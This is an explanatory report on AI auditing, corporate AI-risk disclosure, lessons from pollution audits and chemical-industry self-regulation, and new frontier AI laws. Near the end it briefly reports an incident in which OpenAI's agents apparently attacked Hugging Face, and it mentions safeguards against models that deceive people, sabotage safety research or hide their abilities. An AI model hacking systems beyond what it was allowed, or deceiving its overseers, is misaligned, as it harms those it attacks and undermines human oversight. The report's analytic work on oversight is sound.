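- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

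Duflo and colleagues also had the colleges repeat readings at some plants still audited under the old rules, and found that auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false figures fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. For particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit when the true figure was 59%.

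Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 80%, or 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly when the plant wasn't paying them, so the drop wasn't due to better auditors.

The plants' pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit.

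### What carries over to AI

AI evaluators face the same conflict of interest. A developer usually chooses its evaluators, often pays them, and can decline to invite them back. The pressure may be even stronger than in Gujarat, where an auditor who lost one client could approach hundreds of other plants. There are only a few frontier developers, so an evaluator that loses access to one loses a large part of its potential work.

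Re-checking auditors' work would be a fairly easy practice to copy. A second team could repeat one in five of an auditor's tests, chosen at random. If the auditor had invented ten results, there would be an 89% chance that the second team would re-check at least one of them. The developer would have to keep the exact version of the model that the auditor tested. The second team would also have to compare rates over many runs, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

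Central payment is also practical. It could come from a levy on the industry, a fund run by a regulator, or insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues mention all three but don't recommend one yet, because there is little evidence on which works best.

Random assignment is harder because an expert on biological weapons can't stand in for an expert on computer security, and developers may object to an auditor who has just seen a rival's secrets. A regulator could get some of the benefit by drawing each lead auditor at random from a short list of qualified firms and letting that firm hire specialists.

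Copying only the easiest part would be risky. Duflo and colleagues introduced their changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed, although they have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Re-checks do little if plants keep hiring lenient auditors, and assigning auditors doesn't help much if the fee is too low to cover the work.

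"Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" warns that its results may not apply to other industries. Gujarat had legal pollution limits and standard instruments, so two honest auditors would get similar readings. AI has no agreed limit on how dangerous a model may be, and two honest evaluators can disagree because they used different tests. Gujarat's regulator also often punished violations when it had evidence, and plants probably cut their pollution because they expected accurate reports to have consequences. Under the White House accord, an accurate report goes to the company's own board.

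### Audits that nobody can tell are missing

New York City has the longest experience with compulsory AI audits. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent audit for racial and gender bias every year and publish a summary. They must also tell applicants about the tool.

Five months after the law took effect, 155 students searched for evidence that 391 employers were complying. They found 18 published audits (5%) and 13 notices to applicants (3%), according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). The researchers couldn't say how many of the 95% of employers with no audit found were breaking the law.

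The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, for example because the employer gives its score more weight than any other factor. Two employers could use the same software and have different duties. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. If an employer hasn't published an audit, it might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool doesn't count, or might have done the audit and hidden the result. Outsiders can count the companies that comply but not the ones that don't, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

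The published audits also reported suspiciously good results. Auditors compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Nearly all the audits reported ratios above 0.8, perhaps because the tools were fair or because employers with worse results kept them private. An employer that didn't publish could be fined up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but publishing an audit that revealed bias could help rejected applicants win much more in a lawsuit.

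These figures are from the law's first months. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 public audits by early November 2024, but the audits were hard to locate because the city keeps no central collection.

In December 2025, New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's consumer protection department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. They also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the recommended changes, including better handling of complaints.

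According to the comptroller, the city's officials didn't follow their own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office. A regulator that receives audits of frontier models will need people who can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, or it will make similar mistakes with much more complicated documents.

Frontier AI laws can avoid null compliance more easily, because there are few frontier developers and a legislature can define them by something outsiders can check, such as revenue. It can also require every developer to file its audit in one public place, so a missing report is obvious. The White House accord has the same advantage on a small scale, because outsiders know which six companies should have an auditor by 31 December.

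### Cost, scarce auditors and immature standards

Brundage and colleagues raise several objections to their own proposal. Some of these researchers work for organisations that test AI or would benefit from a larger market for audits, which is a reason to examine how strong the objections are.

Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest developers. The low estimate for a level 2 audit is $1 million, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate of revenue. Staff time and delayed releases would cost it more than the fee. For a startup with $10 million in annual revenue, a basic audit would cost 3% to 6% of revenue, and some small companies might drop a product rather than pay for one. That is a reason to base the required level of audit on how capable a company's models are and how much harm they could do.

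The shortage of auditors is more serious. Only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety testing of frontier AI. If 12 developers each needed ten auditors for half a year (invented figures), the work would take 60 people working full-time for a year, which is possible but would leave far fewer to test new models. There would not be enough auditors for Level 3 audits of every developer. If a law requires more audits than good auditors can do, bad auditors will do some of them. Brundage and colleagues suggest training university researchers and letting specialist groups work under large accounting or security firms.

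Independent auditors are also hard to recruit because many of the best-qualified people used to work for the developers and still own shares in them. The group would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let other team members take part if they disclose theirs. This is looser than ideal, though a stricter rule might leave some audits without anyone who understands the models.

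Auditors may also avoid the riskiest companies. A small firm that publishes a damaging finding could face a lawsuit from a developer with thousands of times its resources. Legal protection would help, but if it is too broad, neither the developer nor a careless auditor will be liable when something goes wrong. Brundage and colleagues would therefore protect only auditors who follow established good practice.

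Immature standards are the hardest problem, because auditors need criteria to audit against, and no detailed and widely accepted criteria for frontier AI exist yet. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association that METR and seven other organisations founded in December 2025, has published a first standard. It covers how evaluators should work, for example by disclosing conflicts of interest and refusing fees that depend on the result, but it doesn't define what counts as a safe model.

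Without such a definition, auditors mostly have to judge a company against its own policy. An auditor could then truthfully confirm that a model met a threshold as weak as xAI's limit on dishonesty. But with detailed official standards, developers might train their models to pass a fixed list of tests that soon went out of date.

Brundage and colleagues would handle this the way American financial regulation does, with a private nonprofit body under government oversight. The body would set broad goals, inspect auditors' work and be able to remove their accreditation, while the detailed tests changed as models did. The United States created such a body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. An AI version would need a law. Until there is one, auditors can at least state in every report which standard they used, who wrote it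 and whether they think it is strict enough.

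## Judging large companies outside the frontier labs

Most large companies don't train the AI they rely on. They buy a model or a finished product, adapt it to their own work, and decide who uses it and for what. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital and a retailer that use the same image-recognition model. The hospital uses it to diagnose skin cancer, and could harm patients with darker skin if the model is less accurate for them. The retailer uses it to process returned goods, and could lose money if fraudsters learn to fool it. Neither company had a say in how the developer trained the model.

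An assessor therefore has to ask a hospital different questions from those it would ask a developer. The hospital can answer for how it chose the model, whether it tested the model on its own patients and what it did when the model failed. For almost everything else, it relies on the supplier's word. Citigroup, a large buyer with plenty of experts, complained in one of its publications that developers' secrecy about training data forces users to "blindly trust their claims".

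Companies that use AI but don't develop it rarely publish anything like a system card. Outsiders mostly have to judge them by their annual reports, which companies write for investors, and their general policies on ethics or responsible AI.

### What the largest companies acknowledge

Saeri and colleagues, most of them at the research group MIT FutureTech, studied these documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model matched passages to the 24 risks in MIT's AI Risk Repository, and a human reviewer made the final decision for each company and risk. Any statement that a risk exists or matters counted as an acknowledgement, even if the company described no response.

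Even by this undemanding standard, 32% of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk. For the largest 1,000, the estimate is 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%. Each of the 100 smaller companies, which were drawn at random, counts as nine in that estimate. This implies that about 35 of them acknowledged a risk, compared with 68 of the 100 largest. Most of the companies that acknowledged no risk do use AI, since at least 186 of the 200 use it in their operations or products.

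Saeri and colleagues compared the acknowledgements with the judgements of 272 AI risk experts, whom they had surveyed separately. The table shows some of the 24 risks.

| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies acknowledging it | Experts' estimated chance of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 39% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 50% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 36% |
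| Loss of privacy | 26% | 44% |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 25% | 37% |
| False information | 16% | 52% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 54% |
| AI pursuing goals of its own (misalignment) | 2% | 39% |
| Developers racing at the expense of safety | 0% | 53% |
| Concentration of power | 0% | 50% |

The first five risks account for more than half of all acknowledgements. Some of these categories sound broader than what companies wrote. Under "weapons and cyberattacks", PepsiCo and T-Mobile warned investors that criminals would use AI to attack them. Under "devaluation of human creativity", Disney and Qualcomm wrote about intellectual property. These are real dangers to the companies themselves, and PepsiCo's and T-Mobile's warnings are not about their own AI. For each acknowledgement, an assessor should note who would be harmed and whose AI would cause the harm, because a company can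 mention several AI risks without mentioning any that it creates for others.

### Differences by sector and role

Among the 100 largest companies, those in the information sector, such as software, media and telecoms firms, acknowledged an average of 7.1 risks. The average was 3.0 for makers of computers and electronics, 2.9 in finance, 2.4 in chemicals and pharmaceuticals, and 0.6 in a mixed group that includes mining, construction and most other manufacturing. The information sector still averaged 4.8 without the companies that build general-purpose models, so they account for only part of its lead.

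Companies that build general-purpose models averaged 8.1 risks, compared with 3.0 for companies that use AI. The groups overlap because most developers also use AI.

The experts had also rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk on a five-point scale. For each extra point, companies were 7.4 percentage points more likely to acknowledge the risk. So companies pay some attention to their own exposure, but those in sectors rated "extremely vulnerable" to a risk still failed to acknowledge it 77% of the time.

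Companies that experts judged more responsible for dealing with a risk were no more likely than other companies to acknowledge it. The experts rated the responsibility of general-purpose model developers at 4.9 out of 5 for misalignment and 4.6 for discrimination, yet 15% of these developers acknowledged misalignment and 85% acknowledged discrimination. For companies that use AI, the experts gave the highest rating to failures that arise when several AI systems interact. Only one of the 96 largest such companies mentioned this risk.

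This finding is weaker than it looks. The experts' ratings for companies that use AI all lay between 3.7 and 4.7, so a pattern would be hard to detect. Saeri and colleagues also left out model cards, where developers often discuss misalignment, and their sample of listed companies did not include OpenAI or Anthropic. The lack of a link between severity and acknowledgement is also uncertain. The correlation was −0.16, with an interval from −0.54 to 0.28 because there were so few risks to compare.

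### Why acknowledging a risk is not managing it

A company can mention a risk in one sentence and do nothing about it, or manage the risk well without reporting it. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure to reduce AI risks but only 68 acknowledged any risk, so at least three described a safeguard without saying what it was meant to prevent. Saeri and colleagues had planned to match safeguards to risks, but companies rarely gave enough detail.

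Some companies describe specific risks and how they address them. In its code of ethics, L'Oréal instructs staff not to release a tool that recommends skin products but works less well on certain skin tones. Microsoft reported that a model guessed sensitive attributes from users' voices in 27% of test prompts, but in 0.4% when instructed not to. Microsoft's statement is more useful because it includes a risk, a safeguard and a measured result, and an outsider could ask to see the test.

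Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design. Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence how they collected, analysed or reported the data. The bank is not one of the 200 companies, but some of MIT FutureTech's other funders are. The researchers have published their data and code, so a sceptic can check the results.

Missing documents are probably a bigger problem. The researchers invited 173 companies to correct the record, and only 16 replied. They also collected most of the documents in January and February 2026, and some companies have probably published more since. The true share of silent companies may be somewhat below 62%.

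### More statements about AI risk, but few details

British annual reports, in which UK law requires companies to describe their principal risks, show how such statements have changed over time. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, which the UK AI Security Institute funded, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to classify 9,821 reports by 1,362 UK-listed companies, published from 2020 to early 2026. They checked the model against 474 passages that a person had labelled. It found 97% of the passages about AI risk, and 82% of its risk labels were correct.

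They also rated how much substance each passage had. The examples in the table are theirs.

| Rating | Meaning | Example | Share of 2025 reports mentioning AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | Could appear in any company's report | AI "may impact our business" | About 11% |
| Moderate | Names an area of risk, but no mechanism or response | AI regulation may affect compliance | 78.5% |
| Substantive | Explains the mechanism and gives specific controls, systems or targets | £5 million to make three high-risk systems comply with the EU's AI Act by a set date | 10.4% |

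The share of all reports that mentioned AI risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, and the share with substantive statements rose from 0.3% to 4.3%. Among reports that mention AI risk, the share with substantive statements has stayed at about a tenth since 2023.

The 4.3% may be a little low. Jaworski and Sutton gave each report the rating that most of its passages received, so a report with one detailed passage and three vague ones counts as moderate. They also call the ratings approximate, because the line between moderate and substantive is a matter of judgement.

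They offer four explanations for the vagueness, which could all be partly true:

- Annual reports may simply encourage cautious, general language, whatever a company does internally.
- Boards may not yet have the processes or data to be specific.
- Companies may mention AI mainly to show regulators and investors that they are aware of it.
- Details could expose a company to lawsuits or worry investors.

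A change in the UK's corporate governance code may help to distinguish between the four explanations. For financial years starting in 2026 or later, boards that apply the code must declare whether their most important internal controls worked. If companies soon describe their AI controls in detail, they probably already had the information but lacked a reason to publish it. If they remain vague, any of the four explanations could still be true, and an assessor would have to look at internal documents to find out which.

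Annual reports are an even worse source on suppliers and incidents. Only 19% of the 2025 reports mentioned an AI supplier, and some of those did not name it. Microsoft was named most often, in 98 reports, followed by Google, Amazon and OpenAI. If many companies depend on the same few suppliers, one faulty update could affect them all, but investors can't tell from annual reports how common that dependence is. Jaworski and Sutton found only four reports in the whole collection that described harm AI had already caused, whether the company's own AI or someone else's.

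### What companies say in surveys

A survey can reveal what companies don't publish, as long as people answer honestly. Stanford HAI took its figures on responsible AI from a survey it ran with the consulting firm McKinsey. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports that about 500 organisations took part between December 2025 and January 2026, none of them in China. Respondents were responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk or investment. McKinsey names no outside funder. It sells companies advice on using AI, so it benefits if they conclude that they should do more.

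The share of organisations without any responsible AI policy fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. Practice improved more slowly, with the average on McKinsey's four-level scale rising from 2.0 to 2.3. Level 2 means a company is still building its practices into everyday work. The gap between policy and practice could be decoupling or the normal delay between writing a policy and carrying it out. The true share without a policy is probably above 11%, because companies with nobody in charge of AI risk were less likely to take part in the survey.

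The managers worry about different risks from the ones companies write about. In the survey, 74% considered inaccuracy a relevant risk and 30% said the same of fairness. In the MIT study, discrimination was the risk that large companies acknowledged most, and only 16% acknowledged false information. The definitions and samples differ, but companies may be writing about the risks the public expects to read about rather than the ones that worry their own staff. Managers also don't act on every risk they recognise. In the survey, 44% considered unintended actions by AI systems relevant, but only 29% were working to reduce that risk.

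About 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in each year. Among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, and the share that rated their own response as excellent fell from 28% to 18%. The 2025 figures come from only about 40 organisations, so the changes may be partly due to chance. The 8% rate is far above the four cases in 9,821 annual reports, which suggests that companies leave most incidents out of their annual reports.

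Besides the gaps in knowledge and budget, 38% of organisations named technical limitations as an obstacle to responsible AI. Only 14% named a lack of executive support, though managers may hesitate to criticise their bosses. McKinsey also found that organisations that spend more on responsible AI get more value from AI, and concluded that the spending creates the value. An equally possible explanation is that companies already doing well with AI have more money to spend on making it safe.

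### What to ask a bank

Suppose a large bank uses a supplier's language model to summarise loan applications and recommend decisions. Saeri and colleagues' proposal for standard disclosures provides a starting list of risks. Every large company would report on a few common risks, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks. Financial companies would add fraud, and companies that use AI would add failures involving several AI systems. The experts also rated finance as extremely vulnerable to discrimination, so the bank should cover that too.

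The supplier's own figures won't show whether the model treats applicants fairly. Suppose the model is right about 98% of 1,000 applicants, of whom 900 have ordinary jobs and 100 are self-employed. It could be right about all 900 and wrong about 20 of the 100, an error rate of one in five for self-employed applicants. The bank would discover this only by testing the model on its own applicants and breaking down the results by group.

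The table lists what an assessor could ask for. A bank's own rules may use different names for these documents.

| What to find out | Documents from the bank | Terms in the supplier's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Where the bank uses AI | A list of systems, with the purpose, supplier and responsible manager for each | The names of subcontractors, including whoever built the underlying model |
| Whether the model works for its customers | Tests on past applications, by group | Test results for the exact version the bank uses |
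| What happens after an update | Results of repeat tests | Advance notice, and time to stay on the old version |
| What happens to customers' data | Rules on what staff may enter | Limits on storing the data or training on it |
| Who hears about failures | The incident log and reports to the board | A deadline for reporting flaws and security breaches |
| Whether anyone can check the supplier | The bank's own review of the supplier | A right to audit, or to read an independent audit |
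| Whether the bank could stop using the model | A tested plan for lending without it | Terms for leaving, and who pays for harm |

The terms on versions and updates matter a lot, because two models from one developer can behave very differently, as Google's did in Gray Swan's tests.

Some of these documents may already exist. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires a company to list every control and justify including or excluding it. Financial companies in the EU must report major IT incidents to regulators, who could compare those reports with the companies' logs.

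Banks that use AI models to advise on loans often say that a person makes the final decision. An assessor can ask how often loan officers reject the model's advice. If they accept 995 of 1,000 recommendations, either the advice is excellent or they have stopped checking it. To find out which, the bank could give the officers old applications, include 50 recommendations it knows to be wrong, and count how many they catch.

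A large buyer can impose terms on its suppliers. The energy equipment maker GE Vernova, for instance, requires them to keep a catalogue of trusted data sources to protect against attackers who plant misleading data. A small hospital probably has to accept a supplier's standard contract, and marking it down for terms it could not get would be unfair. But the hospital can still test the model on its own patients and use it only for tasks where staff would notice a mistake.

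### Why these companies differ

Size is strongly linked to whether a company mentions AI risk, partly because large companies use more AI. Saeri and colleagues cite official figures for August 2026 showing that 42% of US companies with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 22% of all US businesses. Large companies also publish more, so researchers have more chances to find a relevant sentence.

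The effect of regulation is harder to separate from the effect of size. In Britain, 57.8% of 2025 reports from companies on the London Stock Exchange's Main Market mentioned AI risk, compared with 6.4% on AIM, the exchange's market for smaller companies, which has lighter rules. Less use of AI doesn't explain the whole gap, because in 30% of AIM reports the company said it used AI.

Jaworski and Sutton's figures allow a rough comparison within the Main Market, where companies face broadly similar rules. AI risk was mentioned in 63% of reports from companies in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest. The share works out at about 25% for the other 97 Main Market reports, or about a third counting the many unlabelled reports that probably belong to that market. Size therefore seems to matter even when the rules are similar. The further drop to 6.4% on AIM may be due to its lighter rules, but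 AIM companies also tend to be even smaller.

Sector also matters, and not only because regulation differs between sectors. Banks and insurers face much closer supervision than electronics makers, yet the largest companies in both groups acknowledged about three AI risks each. Differences in AI use don't fully explain the variation between sectors either. Among British companies that run data infrastructure, 55% of reports said the company used AI but only 10% mentioned AI risk, though the sample was only 20 reports.

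Fear of lawsuits is a more plausible explanation than the cost of safety work for why 32 of the world's 100 most valuable companies are silent. Cost can't explain their silence, because a sentence in an annual report costs almost nothing to write. It could still limit what companies, especially small ones, do about the risks. In the McKinsey survey, 41% of organisations with at least $30 billion in revenue expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, $25 million is 0.08% of revenue. A company with $50 million in revenue would spend 2% of it on a $1 million programme.

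Size and sector best explain why some companies disclose nothing about how they govern AI, and regulation probably adds to their effect. They are a much weaker excuse for vague disclosures. A fair comparison for a large bank is another large bank under the same rules. If one publishes its test results and the other offers only general statements, neither size nor sector can account for the difference.

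## What has raised standards, in AI and in other industries

An improvement that follows a new rule may have nothing to do with the rule. Suppose developers covered by a new law score 40 out of 100 for incident reporting the year before it takes effect and 60 the year after. If similar developers outside the law went from 35 to 50 over the same period, the law probably accounts for only 5 of the 20 points. This comparison, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have improved by the same amount without the law.

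Companies often act once they expect a rule, so the measured effect depends on when the comparison starts. If the covered developers had scored 30 before legislators took up the bill, and the others were already at 35, the law's effect would be 15 points, not 5. A rule can also change companies it doesn't cover, for example if customers start asking all companies for the same reports. And when a programme is voluntary, its members may differ from other companies from the start.

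There are too few frontier developers, and too few years of data on them, for a convincing study of this kind. Researchers have much better data on polluters, whose emissions governments have recorded for decades.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

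King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme listed over 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies chose their own targets and assessed their own progress, with no outside check required. The industry association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Most AI safety frameworks work similarly.

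King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using data on the toxic emissions that plants had to report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit each year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

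Members were dirtier than similar companies when the programme began, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members. The slower improvement is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, a test that relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. But none of their tests showed members improving faster. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, so a member could truthfully advertise a large cut that the programme had not caused.

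A programme without penalties appeals most to companies with the most to fear from outsiders. Heavy polluters faced more lawsuits, campaigns and inspections, and after an accident they could point to their membership as evidence of following accepted practice. Membership also made careful and careless companies look alike. Weak performers therefore had reasons to belong, but many were probably already in the trade association when it made the programme compulsory. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join later.

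The programme may still have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to other chemical companies after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. A voluntary programme can therefore benefit its members without making the public safer.

King and Lenox contrast this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that one detailed study credits with reducing the risk of accidents at American nuclear plants. The institute had fewer companies to supervise, and regulation limited competition between them. It was also backed by a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice passed its findings to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

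### Later studies of the programme

The main weakness in King and Lenox's study is that members might have polluted more even without the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were measuring. For example, strict local regulation of a company's plant in New Jersey might make the company more likely to join, but should not directly change pollution at its plant in Louisiana.

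Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. The size of this effect is uncertain. In an earlier draft with fewer plants, they found no average effect on pollution per employee in most tests, and an increase of 7% to 9% in a few. Neither version supports the claim that the programme reduced pollution.

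Membership does appear to have reduced accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that it prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15% if the starting rate was the same, which is still a real benefit.

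One explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If so, AI companies' voluntary rules should work best against failures that hurt the companies, such as the theft of a model, and worst against failures that mostly hurt other people.

From 2005, members of Responsible Care had to get certification from an outside body. King's essay *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) lists impartial checks among the features of successful programmes and says his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care improve. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no detectable effect on average emissions. *The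 effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either.

Certification may still have had an effect too small for these studies to detect. But if the programme set no limit on pollution, a certifier could confirm that a company followed its procedures without finding out whether they reduced pollution much. The pollution audits in Gujarat checked readings against legal limits, and they did cut emissions once auditors no longer depended on the plants.

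### When British companies had to report their emissions

Since October 2013, the UK has required listed companies to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports, though the law did not require them to emit less. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 companies under this law with 104 listed companies in other European countries from 2009 to 2018. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross profit margins.

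Much of the information was already public. Large European plants had to report their emissions to a register, but anyone who wanted a company's total had to find out which plants it owned and add up their figures. More than two thirds of the British companies also took part in a voluntary disclosure scheme. The law put one figure in a document that investors read, and this seems to have had an effect that scattered and voluntary disclosure did not.

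Downar and colleagues could also use data from the register that independent verifiers had checked both before and after the law. They left out electricity producers because a new British carbon charge gave those companies another reason to cut emissions in the same year.

Other estimates of the law's effect are larger. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, put the reduction at about 16%, and an earlier draft by Downar and colleagues put it at 14% to 18%. The published figure of 8% is the lowest of these estimates, but it comes from only 24 British companies and covers only their European plants. The law also required other environmental reporting, which may have contributed to the reduction.

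Climate reporting moved from inconsistent voluntary statements to a common format in 2017 and then to legal requirements. Saeri and colleagues place AI risk reporting at the start of that path. Similar legal requirements will be hard to write for AI, because AI risk has no unit like a tonne of carbon dioxide, but a law could require a few figures that auditors can check, such as the number of serious incidents, the hours people spent testing each model, and the share of dangerous requests that its safeguards blocked. Comparing that share between companies would require a common set of test requests.

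### What the new AI laws require

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The EU's AI Act sets legal duties, and developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show how they meet them. The table lists the main terms of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU rules, with the EU dates originally set in the Act.

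| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Main targets | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" |
| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Give it to the European Commission |
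| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about compliance and requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Williams and Freund note that these summaries should contain much the same information as Anthropic's voluntary Risk Reports, though the Risk Reports are public.

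If Anthropic earned revenue at its third-quarter rate for a year, the maximum European fine would be about $2 billion, or 2,000 times California's maximum of $1 million for one violation. A company is unlikely to delay an important model to avoid a $1 million fine, though a court case would also take up its time and damage its reputation.

The American laws mostly hold a company to its own framework, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less or by writing a vague policy, which is harder to break. Regulators can prevent this only if the law also sets a minimum standard.

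### What changed as the deadlines approached

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines neared. The four other companies in its index, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, had published none. The deadlines may have led the first five companies to improve their frameworks. But all five had already published one before California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, so the law didn't prompt those first versions unless the companies were acting in anticipation of it.

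Voluntary deadlines also had some effect. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish a framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, and Meta published its own that month. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before Seoul. Of the other 15 signatories in SaferAI's count, nine published one after promising to. Some of those nine may also have been preparing for regulation, since California and the EU were already working on laws.

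By mid-2026, four of the five companies had also softened their pledges to pause, which weakened the documents in an important way. SB 53 might have contributed, since breaking a promise could now violate the law. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect. But it cited its competitors' conduct as the reason, and it had already written a separate framework to comply with the law. OpenAI did the same in May. A reader should therefore check which of a company's documents are legally enforceable.

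The EU's effect is harder to see from outside. Developers give their frameworks to the Commission and have to publish a summary only in some circumstances, so Mistral's lack of a public framework is not evidence that it broke European rules. But customers and journalists may know less about Mistral's safety rules than the Commission does.

### Complaints and investigations

The first public allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI's own framework required special safeguards for such a model. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

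OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't. It admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the model's safety report. It also said it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on indirect measures and its experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

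OpenAI published its interpretation of the framework together with the model that benefited from it, so outsiders had no chance to object before the release. It should have clarified the framework beforehand. The complaint doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the law, and California's attorney general would not say whether his office was investigating.

In September, after OpenAI released its Astra models, the Midas Project also alleged that the company had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). This allegation should be easier to settle, because anyone can check whether the assessments have been published.

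OpenAI's most serious known incident, the July attack by its agents on Hugging Face, fell outside SB 53, California's AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, the legislator behind both, told Pho that settling for the narrower law had been a mistake.

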